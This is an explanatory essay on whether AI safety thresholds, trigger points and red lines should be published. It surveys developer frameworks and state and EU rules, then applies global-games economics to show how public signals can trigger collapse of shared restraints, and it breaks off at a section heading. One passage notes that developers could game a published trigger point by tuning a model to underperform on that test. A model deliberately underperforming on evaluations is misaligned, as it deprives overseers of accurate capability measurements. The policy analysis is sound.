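# Should AI safety thresholds and red lines be made public?

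## Thresholds, trigger points and red lines, and what publishing them can mean

AI safety thresholds are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards to a model, hold it back or stop work on it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, have published such thresholds since 2023. California and New York have passed laws about them, and a campaign backed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state wants governments to add limits that would apply whatever safeguards are in place. Publishing a threshold lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its word and lets rival developers adjust to each other. But rivals may also use it to judge how hard to push, and engineers may use it to work out which score to stay under.

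People on all sides use terms like "threshold" and "red line" loosely. Strictly, a capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards or a halt. A developer's written policy linking such thresholds to safeguards is called a frontier safety framework. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The version that took effect on 8 July sets several thresholds, including one at the point where a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

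A trigger point is the measured value that counts as reaching a threshold, such as a test score or an amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Legislators like compute because it is easy to count. California's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act began with the same figure plus a second test, compute costs above $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. The compute figure is a proxy for abilities that are much harder to measure, so passing it does not in itself make a model dangerous.

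A red line is a behaviour, use or capability that someone declares off-limits, whatever the safeguards. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, describe red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples include giving an AI system nuclear launch authority and developing systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation. They leave the choice of a particular list to scientists and diplomats, but asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. At the Human Rights Council in September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two months later nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft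 and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), which contains no prohibition of this kind.

A developer may continue past a threshold if its safeguards are good enough, but may not cross a red line whatever its safeguards. Campaigners for red lines blur this distinction when they cite company frameworks as red lines already at work. They quote OpenAI's pledge to halt development of models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That is a capability threshold, because the halt ends once the safeguards are specified. The Oxford-hosted *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) distinguishes between training compute thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines, which seems wiser. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) includes both ideas. It calls for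 a debate on whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits, and separately proposes graduated boundaries for autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards and limits as autonomy and risk increase.

A company can run its own safety programme on a threshold it keeps secret, but a red line can't restrain anyone else unless they know about it.

### Five things to publish or withhold

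"Publishing a threshold" can mean five different things, and a developer or government can do each without the others.

1. The threshold in words: the ability that causes concern.
2. The numerical trigger point: the score or quantity that counts as having that ability.
3. The test: the questions, tasks and procedure that produce the number.
4. The distance to the threshold: how close the developer's current best model is to the trigger point.
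5. The promised response: what the developer will do when a model gets there.

Exam boards make this kind of separation. They may announce the pass mark, keep the questions secret until the exam and send each candidate's result only to that candidate.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how uneven the mixture can be in AI. The wording is public and unusually exact. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to take a new agent all the way from design to dissemination, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes add that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and that the weapons could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Another footnote defines "otherwise" as in a world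 with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed baseline, the threshold would become harder to reach each year as ordinary tools improved.

Anthropic has not published a trigger point. The figures in the footnotes describe an imagined team and do not specify what a model must score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

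Anthropic comes closer to a numerical threshold for a different danger, the automation of AI research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI progress to run at double its baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Applying this test still takes a good deal of judgement, since somebody has to estimate the baseline and decide what caused the change, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But it gives outsiders something specific to dispute, and the biological threshold has no equivalent.

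Anthropic also does not name the biological test in advance. It stopped specifying evaluations ahead of time in October 2024 and now asks its staff to make a reasoned case about what a model can do. It argues that fixed tests may miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. The public learns about the evaluations afterwards, through a Risk Report that Anthropic promises every three to six months, which includes the evaluations and their results, subject to redactions.

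Without a numerical trigger point, readers cannot measure how close a model is to a threshold. Anthropic commits only to discussing whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and that discussion need not cover every model. Risk Reports must include every publicly deployed model, but they must include a model in internal use only if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. Anthropic would not have to report on an unreleased model whose one remarkable advance was in biology. The reports therefore mainly show where the released models stand, and Anthropic's most capable internal model may be closer to a threshold.

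Anthropic has published its planned response to the biological threshold, along with a much stricter recommendation for the whole industry. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons (filters that screen for dangerous content, access controls, and bounties for people who find ways round them) to a wider set of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. It recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its model would not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic declines to bind itself to that standard unilaterally, arguing that if one developer paused while others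 continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does not promise to pause at the biological threshold, though it keeps the freedom to do so.

The five items also depend on one another across companies. For models that cross the automated-research threshold, Anthropic does promise to delay development if necessary, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when all the competitors who have one, or soon will, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether these conditions are met. Its promised response therefore depends on other companies' distance from the threshold, which is the item they publish least precisely.

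Anthropic publishes a careful description of its threshold without a number, but the US government has done almost the opposite for cyber capabilities by ordering a measurement that the public cannot inspect. An executive order printed in the Federal Register (2026) on 5 June requires agencies to build a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a designation made by the director of the National Security Agency. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, gives the deadline as 1 August and places the process within a voluntary framework for secure deployment. The order makes public that there will be a threshold and what kind of ability it concerns. The benchmarking is secret, although officials may share assessments with developers and researchers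 as appropriate.

### What developers have to publish

The duty to publish began with voluntary commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. A group of companies that included OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, also commits them to publish updates explaining any later changes of approach and the reasons for them. They pledged to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and that condition makes these capability thresholds rather than red lines. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

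California turned much of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date. A large frontier developer must write a framework, follow it and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on its website. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the required contents, which include how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must also publish transparency reports. Developers must therefore describe their thresholds in words and give some account of their testing, but they don't have to choose a numerical trigger point, let alone the same one as their competitors.

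New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as an alignment with California. According to another law firm, Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework. The duty to adhere means a regulator can hold a company to what it publishes. The Act also lets New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules, so developers could have to disclose more.

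The European Union asks companies to disclose less to the public and more to regulators. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, covers the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the chapter offers one way to meet obligations that the EU's AI Act imposes whether or not a company signs. Signatories give their frameworks and reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, with sensitive material removed, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know trigger points and test results that a company's customers and competitors do not.

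The Paris signatories went a little further in the areas where these laws require least. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and stress-test results. Developers also committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Comparable results would make it much easier to see how far each company is from its thresholds. However, the declaration does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive, and most findings from a biological or cyber test could be classed that way.

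### The dispute over publication

Supporters of publication argue first that it helps developers coordinate. Many developers might hold back if they expected the others to, but for that they need a public signal, one that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. A private assurance to one rival is not enough, because the other rivals cannot count on it. Anthropic similarly writes that commitments like its own may help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom", provided that other developers invest in showing that they take safety seriously. Publication also helps regulators, employees and journalists hold a company to account, since they can compare its conduct only with a text they have seen. Campaigners for red lines want every advanced developer to answer to shared thresholds for much the same reason. A public promise is also harder to drop, because critics can see a company weaken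 it, whereas executives can relax a secret one without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic counts on this pressure inside the company as well. It publishes safety goals partly to make teams give priority to work that competes with commercial deadlines, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to meet it.

Opponents of full disclosure worry first about racing, which means cutting safety or speeding up because of what rivals have or may soon have. If developers publish how far they are from a threshold, the laggard learns how far behind it is and the leader learns how small its lead is. Publishing a trigger point also encourages gaming, which means changing the measured result without changing the risk it stands for. A developer that knows the critical score can stop just below it or tune the model to do badly on that one test. The same worry applies to proposals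 to cap pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before later training. Opponents also object on security grounds. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a pathogen can partly teach someone how to build one, and thieves can learn which company is closest to a dangerous capability and so whose model to steal. Finally, opponents fear a run, in which each party rushes to defect because it expects the others to. If several companies are each holding back on condition that the rest do, a public announcement that one is about to defect can lead them all to defect at once, including some that would have kept waiting if they had only their private guesses.

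## Global games and the effect of public signals on coordination and runs

The theory of runs begins with banks, which let depositors withdraw whenever they like but lend their money out for years. If only the people who need cash withdraw, everybody gets paid. But if most depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its loans at a loss and runs out of money, so the last depositors in line get nothing. Diamond and Dybvig, in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that ordinary deposit contracts therefore have several equilibria, which are situations where nobody gains by changing their own choice, given what the others do. One of these equilibria is a run, because depositors leave their money in the bank when they expect others to do the same, but withdraw it when they expect a run, and so cause one.

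Withdrawals in a run are strategic complements, meaning that each person gains more from withdrawing when more of the others withdraw. Defections from a shared limit on AI could be strategic complements too, if each developer is willing to hold back as long as the others do but wants to abandon the limit quickly once they don't.

A theory with two self-fulfilling outcomes can't predict which one will happen, or when. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, point out that Europe's system of linked exchange rates was "ripe" for attack for at least two years before speculators broke it. The two-outcome theory can't explain why it broke then and not a year earlier. For the same reason, it can't show whether a public announcement makes a run more likely.

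### How a little private doubt leaves one outcome

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed a way to select one equilibrium when a game has several. In a global game, each player sees the true state of the world with a small private error. In the simplest example from *Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), two investors each decide whether to put money into a project. Investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other stays out, and staying out pays 0. If both know that θ is 0.4, there are two equilibria: both invest and get 0.4, or both stay out and get nothing.

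Now suppose each investor gets a private reading of θ with a small error. An investor whose reading is below 0 stays out, because she expects to lose even if the other invests. If her reading is just above 0, there is about an even chance that the other investor's reading is lower than hers, and so probably below 0. She expects to invest alone about half the time and to lose almost ½ on average, so she stays out too. This slightly raises the cutoff below which investors stay out, and the same argument then applies to readings just above the new cutoff. Repeating it raises the cutoff to ½, where the expected payoff is zero. Similar reasoning starts from readings above 1, where investing is always profitable, and extends the range in which investors invest down to ½. So each investor invests if her reading is above ½ and stays out otherwise, however small the error. At θ = 0.4 both stay out,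 although both would have gained if both had invested.

A tiny error matters so much because it destroys common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a currency peg is hopeless only if the state of the economy is below 0.2, and speculators' readings of that state are accurate to within 0.01. A speculator who reads 0.30 knows that the peg isn't hopeless. She also knows that the others know it, since their readings are within 0.02 of hers. But each further layer of "she knows that they know" must allow for another 0.02 difference between readings, so the chain breaks after five layers. Doubts about what others believe about others' beliefs are enough to start an attack on a peg that every speculator considers sound.

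In their currency model, Morris and Shin find a single critical state, below which speculators always break the peg and above which they never do. Suppose speculators' private estimates of the state contain very small errors, and mounting an attack costs t. A speculator on the borderline thinks the peg has an even chance of falling, so she attacks only if the gain from devaluation is at least 2t. If everyone knew the state exactly, successful attacks would be possible wherever the gain exceeded t, including on pegs with gains between t and 2t that survive when estimates are slightly wrong.

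Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, get a similar result for banks. Depositors run if and only if the economy is below a critical state, but many of these runs are still panics, in which depositors would have stayed if they had expected others to. The state of the economy determines what they expect each other to do. Promising more to people who withdraw early raises the critical state and so makes a run more likely.

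### The model of a restraint that can collapse

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a general model that covers currency pegs, banks and dictatorships. With little rewording, it also describes a limit on AI. Many developers have accepted a restraint, and each can hold to it or defect. The restraint has strength θ and collapses if the share of developers who defect is at least θ. If θ is 0.6, for example, it collapses once 60% defect. Holding gives a payoff of 0, while defecting gives 1 − c if the restraint collapses and −c if it survives, where c is between 0 and 1. A developer therefore defects if it thinks the probability of collapse is at least c.

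Only the difference between defecting and holding affects a developer's choice, so holding can be assigned a value of zero even if being left behind hurts the developer. The parameter c summarizes that difference across the two outcomes. If defecting leaves a developer 3 units better off than holding when the restraint collapses, and 2 units worse off when it survives, then c = 2/(3 + 2) = 0.4.

If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are again two equilibria, one in which every developer defects and one in which none does. Suppose instead that each developer has only a private reading x, equal to θ plus a normally distributed error. The precision of the reading, β, is one divided by the variance of the error. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

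1. Suppose developers defect when their reading is below some cutoff x*. At strength θ, the share who defect is Φ(√β(x* − θ)). The restraint collapses at every strength up to θ*, where that share is just enough: θ* = Φ(√β(x* − θ*)).
2. A developer whose reading is exactly x* must be indifferent, so its estimate of the chance of collapse must equal c. That estimate is Φ(√β(θ* − x*)), which by the symmetry of the normal curve is 1 − θ*.

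Setting 1 − θ* equal to c gives

θ* = 1 − c.

With c = 0.4, every restraint weaker than 0.6 collapses, including one of strength 0.5 that would have lasted if most developers had stayed. This critical strength doesn't depend on β, the precision of private information. Higher precision only makes the change in behavior sharper, with nearly all developers defecting just below 0.6 and hardly any just above it.

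In their survey, Morris and Shin offer a shortcut to the same answer. A developer on the borderline doesn't know whether its reading is high or low compared with the others', so it can treat every share of defectors from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the share is at least θ is then 1 − θ, and the developer does better by defecting when this chance is above c.

### What a public signal does to it

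Now let everyone also see a public signal z of the restraint's strength, with precision α. The first step stays the same. In the second, each developer combines the two pieces of information, weighting each by its precision, so its best estimate of θ is (βx + αz)/(α + β), with total precision α + β. The borderline condition becomes

Φ(√(α+β) × [θ* − (βx* + αz)/(α+β)]) = c.

The first step gives x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β. Putting that in and rearranging leaves one equation for the critical strength:

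αθ* − √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) = αz + √(α+β) Φ⁻¹(c).

With α = 0, the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − c. The number of solutions depends on the left-hand side. As θ* rises, αθ* grows at rate α, while √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) grows at a rate of at least √(2πβ). If α is no more than √(2πβ), the left-hand side falls throughout and crosses the right-hand side once. If α is larger, the left-hand side falls, rises and falls again, and for some values of z it crosses the right-hand side three times. The outcome is therefore unique for every z only if α ≤ √(2πβ).

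The table works this out for β = 1 and c = 0.5, where the limit on α is about 2.51.

| Precision of public signal (α) | Public signal (z) | Restraints collapse below (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (private signals only) | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.007, 0.5 or 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9998 |

At α = 1, the public signal already affects developers' decisions more than its information about θ justifies. When z drops from 0.5 to 0.3, each developer lowers its estimate of θ by only 0.1, because it gives the public signal half the weight. A private reading 0.2 higher would offset that. But the private reading a developer needs in order to stay rises by 0.46, from 0.50 to 0.96. The rise is larger than 0.2 because each developer knows that all the others have seen the bad news too.

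In a closely related investment game, Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier and show that it is largest just before the outcome stops being unique. As indirect evidence, they cite Michael Chwe's finding that advertisers pay more per viewer for very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, when they sell products that people prefer to buy if others do.

At α = 5, there are three solutions when the public signal z is between about 0.36 and 0.64. The middle one is unstable because a slight shift in expectations towards defecting makes more developers want to defect, which shifts expectations further. The two realistic outcomes are that almost no restraints collapse or that almost all do, and nothing the developers know about θ determines which. Outside that range of z, there is only one outcome, but it is extreme. Nearly every restraint survives at a signal of 0.7, and nearly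 every one collapses at 0.3.

Better private information reduces this danger. If β rises from 1 to 4, the limit on α doubles to about 5.01, and the case with three solutions again has only one. An exact public figure is therefore riskiest where developers have little private information about one another.

Based on their currency model, Morris and Shin recommended prominent public announcements to restore common knowledge that a currency is sound. Ideally, these would resemble a town hall meeting, where everyone can see everyone else listening. This works if the news is good enough that nobody would profit from attacking. But if the currency is in the vulnerable range, common knowledge makes both calm and an attack possible again. Their model implies that an announcement then helps only if it also leads people to expect calm.

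### When the announcement itself is news

So far we have not specified a source for z. In practice, the people who make announcements about a restraint usually have an interest in keeping it. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) adds a defender, such as a central bank, who knows the true strength of the status quo and can raise the cost of attacking, c, before anyone moves. This should help, since the collapse point, 1 − c, falls as c rises. But raising c is expensive, so the defender won't pay for it if the status quo is too weak to be worth the money or strong enough to survive without help. Intervention therefore reveals that the status quo is of intermediate strength and that the defender is worried.

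The outcome then depends on how developers interpret an increase in c. Suppose that c starts at 0.4, so restraints weaker than 0.6 collapse without intervention, and that raising c to a certain level would reduce the defender's payoff by 0.2. If developers treat the increase as a cue to stay, the defender raises c whenever the restraint is worth at least 0.2 and in real danger, and only restraints weaker than 0.2 collapse. If developers ignore the increase, the defender has no reason to raise c, and all restraints weaker than 0.6 collapse as before. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the defender can't choose between them, which is why Angeletos and colleagues use the term "policy trap".

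Partly hiding the intervention doesn't solve this, because multiple outcomes remain possible even when each player observes the policy with a private error. The policy also doesn't need to affect the attackers directly. A purely symbolic action is enough if the defender sacrifices something to take it. A single outcome returns if the defender fixes the policy before learning how strong the restraint is. For AI, this is an argument for setting penalties and reporting rules early and on a fixed schedule. A government that suddenly doubles the fine for breaking a limit may deter developers, or it may convince them that the limit is about to fail.

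Restraints can also be attacked more than once. In their 2007 paper, Angeletos and colleagues let players attack repeatedly while private information accumulates. A restraint's survival is public information, since everybody then knows that it was too strong for that attack to break. With β = 1, α = 1, c = 0.5 and a fairly optimistic starting belief of z = 1, the first round breaks only restraints weaker than about 0.22. Afterwards nobody attacks for a while. But as developers learn more privately, they give the first-round result less weight, and another attack becomes possible. In this example, a restraint of strength 0.4 can survive the first attack and fall to a later one, whereas anything stronger than 0.5 survives them all.

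The model therefore produces quiet phases, in which no attack is possible, and tense phases, in which an attack may or may not happen. A restraint's strength may determine whether it eventually collapses, but not when. If new public information arrives in every period, there are always multiple equilibria, however precise the public and private information is, and one bad announcement can turn a quiet phase into a tense one. Raising the penalty for defecting can hold off an attack, but the increase needed may grow as participants learn more, so raising it may only postpone the collapse.

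### Leaving a limit and joining a stop

None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying the model to AI developers is an inference, and the numbers are only illustrations. The model applies in opposite ways depending on what the developers would be abandoning.

| In the model | Leaving a shared limit | Joining a stop |
|---|---|---|
| The existing state of affairs | Developers respect the limit | Developers race |
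| "Defecting" | Training or releasing a model past the limit | Halting development |
| θ | Share of developers whose departure ends the limit | Share whose halt makes the stop take hold |
| c | Risk in leaving while the limit survives: fines, lost customers, angry staff | Risk in halting while the others carry on: lost market, lost talent |
| What a safety advocate wants | A low θ*, so that few limits collapse | A high θ*, so that many stops succeed |

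Take c = 0.8, which means that a developer loses a lot by moving alone. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone is, in these terms, that c is high. With private signals only, θ* is 0.2. This is good for existing limits, because only the weakest collapse, but bad for a stop that has yet to begin, because it gets going only if a fifth of developers are enough to make it work.

With a precise public signal (α = 5, β = 1 and z = 0.2), the equation again has three solutions, at about 0.001, 0.74 and 0.96. The signal is bad for an existing limit, which was already safe at any strength above 0.2, because it creates an equilibrium in which almost any limit collapses. Advocates of a stop should welcome the same signal. They lose very little in the worst equilibrium, since few stops would have succeeded anyway, and in the best one almost every stop succeeds. Precise public information about strength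 therefore looks much more attractive for starting a stop than for protecting a limit that already holds.

A public signal has to be believable, though, and developers' own statements may not be. In their survey, Morris and Shin let the two investors talk before they choose. If the other's choice matters to each investor only when she invests herself, they can share their readings honestly and reach the best outcome. But if each gains a little from the other's investment whether or not she invests, each has a reason to persuade the other to invest while planning to stay out, so they won't be fully honest. AI developers are in the second position, because a rival's halt helps them whether or not they halt too. "We will stop if you will" is therefore weak evidence unless somebody can check it. On this reasoning, Anthropic is right to make its promise to delay in some circumstances depend on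 clear evidence about competitors.

### Publishing the rule and publishing the distance

In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin distinguish two roles of public information, which together have mixed effects on welfare. It conveys news about the state of the world, and it serves as a focal point for what people expect of one another. The balance between these roles is very different for rules than for progress reports.

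A published rule is mostly a focal point. It settles what counts as defecting, so a developer who wants to hold back knows what the others expect. It may also raise c by making breaches easier to punish. But it gives developers little new information about how many defections the limit can survive, so z and α stay roughly the same. Where two outcomes are possible, a clear rule may also lead developers to expect each other to hold back. This last point is informal, because the equations give the possible outcomes but don't determine which one occurs.

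A developer that publishes its distance to a threshold reveals information about the state, θ. If one company is a few months from a model that would make everyone else's restraint pointless, fewer developers have to abandon the limit for it to fail, so θ is lower than people thought. Once the figure is public, all the developers revise their estimates together, and each knows that the others have done so.

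Such reports also have a cumulative effect, because in the 2007 model the precision of public information is the sum of the precisions of all past signals. With β = 1, three independent reports of precision 1 each bring α to 3, above the limit of 2.51, although each report alone is well below it. This assumes that the underlying strength stays the same and that private information doesn't improve between reports, and both assumptions will often be false in AI. Even so, a regulator who checks only whether each report is vague enough could miss the cumulative effect.

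If every developer is far from the threshold, publishing precise distances makes the limit safer, as the case with α = 5 and z = 0.7 shows. But a promise to publish distances also applies in quarters when the news is bad. Promising to publish the rule carries much less of this risk, provided that nobody changes it in a hurry. A sudden change to a threshold can lead others to infer that its author is worried.

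Anthropic's biological threshold, with its exact wording and no public trigger point, is already close to this division.

### Where the model fits AI badly

The global games model assumes a very large number of players, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. Morris and Shin show in their survey that this difference matters less than one might expect in the investment example, where the cutoff is ½ whether there are two players or two million. But chance affects the outcome more when there are few players. If each of five investors has an independent 84% chance of a reading above the cutoff, all five invest only about 42% of the time, whereas in a very large group almost exactly 84% of investors would invest.

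When there are only a few developers, each one's own choice also affects whether the limit holds. In an example with five equal developers and c = 0.5, the limit breaks when three of them leave. In a crowd, a limit of the same strength, 0.6, would hold because 0.6 is above 1 − c. But a borderline developer among the five needs only two of the other four to join it. If it thinks zero, one, two, three and four are equally likely, it puts the chance of collapse at 3/5, so it defects. Limits among a few companies may therefore be more fragile than the crowd formula suggests.

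The model is harder to apply when developers differ in size. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome survives for any number of players and actions as the errors in their information shrink, but which outcome it is may depend on fine details of those errors. So 1 − c is a rough guide at best for three large developers and several small ones with different sources of gossip about each other. A single dominant developer would be worse. In the 2006 paper, Angeletos and colleagues note that one big attacker facing the defender alone would recognise that it could break anything weaker than 1. Developers' uncertainty about each other helps protect a limit, but a developer big enough to break it alone has no such uncertainty.

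The most serious doubt is whether AI races are games of strategic complements. Suppose that a developer that breaks a limit alone wins a market worth 10, that two developers that both break it split the market equally, and that the added risk costs each defector 6. A developer then gains 4 by defecting alone but loses 1 if its rival defects too. Each wants to do the opposite of its rival, so credible news that the rival is about to defect makes it hold back, and the model's implications about runs are reversed. In other races, defecting may pay whatever the rival does, and public signals about the rival's intentions then have no effect on the decision.

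Partial complementarity may be enough to produce a unique outcome. In a bank run, the incentive to withdraw is strongest when just enough depositors have withdrawn to bankrupt the bank, and it weakens after that because there is less left to take. Goldstein and Pauzner still get a unique outcome, requiring only that each extra withdrawal makes withdrawing more tempting as long as waiting is still the better choice. A race could have a similar structure if early defectors gain most and latecomers find the lead already gone. Morris and Shin warn in their survey that if complementarity fails at the cutoff, some patterns of error leave no equilibrium with a simple cutoff.

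In the basic model, the parties also meet only once and can't make binding agreements. Morris and Shin treat its outcome as a benchmark and expect repeated dealings and other institutions to let players do better. AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, share investors and suppliers, and answer to some of the same governments. A developer that expects to need its rivals' cooperation next year has a reason to hold back, and c may understate that reason because it is a one-off cost.

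## Theoretical cases for and against disclosure

In the model of runs, a developer can only hold or defect, but many safety decisions are matters of degree, such as how many weeks to test a model before releasing it. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin studied choices of this kind and found that better public information can leave people worse off. Their finding started a long argument among economists.

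### When a vague announcement is worse than none

Each player in their model picks a number and wants it to be close to both the true state θ and the other players' numbers. The weight on matching the others is r, between 0 and 1, and the weight on matching θ is 1 − r. For AI developers, θ might be the number of weeks of testing that the next generation of models needs. Each developer wants to test for the right number of weeks, but not for much longer or shorter than its rivals. One player's gain from matching the others is another's loss, so the group's total payoff depends only on how close the players' numbers are to θ.

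As before, α is the precision of the public signal and β that of each private one. A player who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, players give it

α/(α + β(1 − r)).

If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.75, that is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Players rationally give the public signal extra weight because they are also guessing what others think. If the two signals are equally precise, a player's best estimate of θ weights her private signal and the public one equally. Her estimate of the others' average estimate gives her private signal a weight of only ¼, because the others haven't seen it, and her estimate of what the others think the others think gives it only ⅛. The more she cares about matching the others, the more these later guesses count, and they depend almost entirely on the public signal.

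Errors in players' private signals differ and partly cancel out, but an error in the public signal shifts everyone in the same direction. The table shows the result for β = 1 and r = 0.75.

| Precision of public signal (α) | Weight players give it | Average squared error | Error if players cared only about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
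| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

When r is above ½, a very vague public signal is worse than none, and making it more precise helps only if α is above (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, which is 0.125 here. An authority choosing how precise to be should therefore publish either nothing or the most precise information it can get. When r is ½ or less, more precision always helps.

Many readers took this as an argument for central banks to say less. Lars Svensson disagreed in a 2006 comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. He pointed out that (2r − 1)(1 − r) reaches its maximum of ⅛ at r = 0.75, so extra precision can do harm only if the variance of the public signal's error is more than eight times that of a private one. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely because central banks spend far more on forecasting than any private firm does. Publishing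 a signal is better than publishing nothing only under a stricter condition, α > (2r − 1)β, where the right-hand side is 0.5 in the table. A public signal as precise as the private ones always meets this condition.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions, with two reservations. First, when r is close to 1, the hurdle for publishing at all is nearly as high as β. Second, the original model assumes that the errors in different signals are independent, which is wrong if everyone shares the same mistaken conventional wisdom. In their example, two players share part of their error, and the authority has one signal that contains this shared error and another that doesn't. If the authority publishes its best estimate from both signals, the players' average squared error is 0.39. If it discards the contaminated signal and publishes a less accurate estimate, the error falls to 0.35.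 Svensson replied in a footnote that milder contamination is a more sensible assumption. With his figure, publishing the best estimate is clearly better, with an error of 0.20.

This debate bears most directly on disclosing the distance to a threshold, because that distance tells developers about the state of the world. Svensson's argument depends on the publisher being well informed. A developer knows its own unreleased model much better than its rivals do, so an exact and honest statement of its distance should easily meet this condition, though a remark that it is "getting close" may not. An agency or journalist who estimates the distance from industry gossip that every developer has already heard is in the position Morris, Shin and Tong describe, and could make a shared mistake worse.

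Svensson's defence of transparency applies to how much developers test, but not to whether a shared limit survives. In the testing case, players adjust by degrees, and there is only one equilibrium however precise the signals are. Exact public signals were dangerous in the previous section because the shared limit there could collapse.

Two later papers reach opposite conclusions by changing what players can see or what the authority can do. Avdjiev, McGuire and Tarashev (2012), in *The Social Value of Policy Signals*, show that the harm from disclosure depends on players being unable to see a common market price. When they can see one, it already pools much of their private information, and a policy signal always brings prices closer to the truth. AI developers can compare each other's released models, but no price pools what they know about unreleased ones. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal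 Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find that the case against disclosure is considerably stronger when the authority can also act directly. A regulator with the power to order safeguards may therefore gain less by publishing what it knows.

### When coordination is worth having

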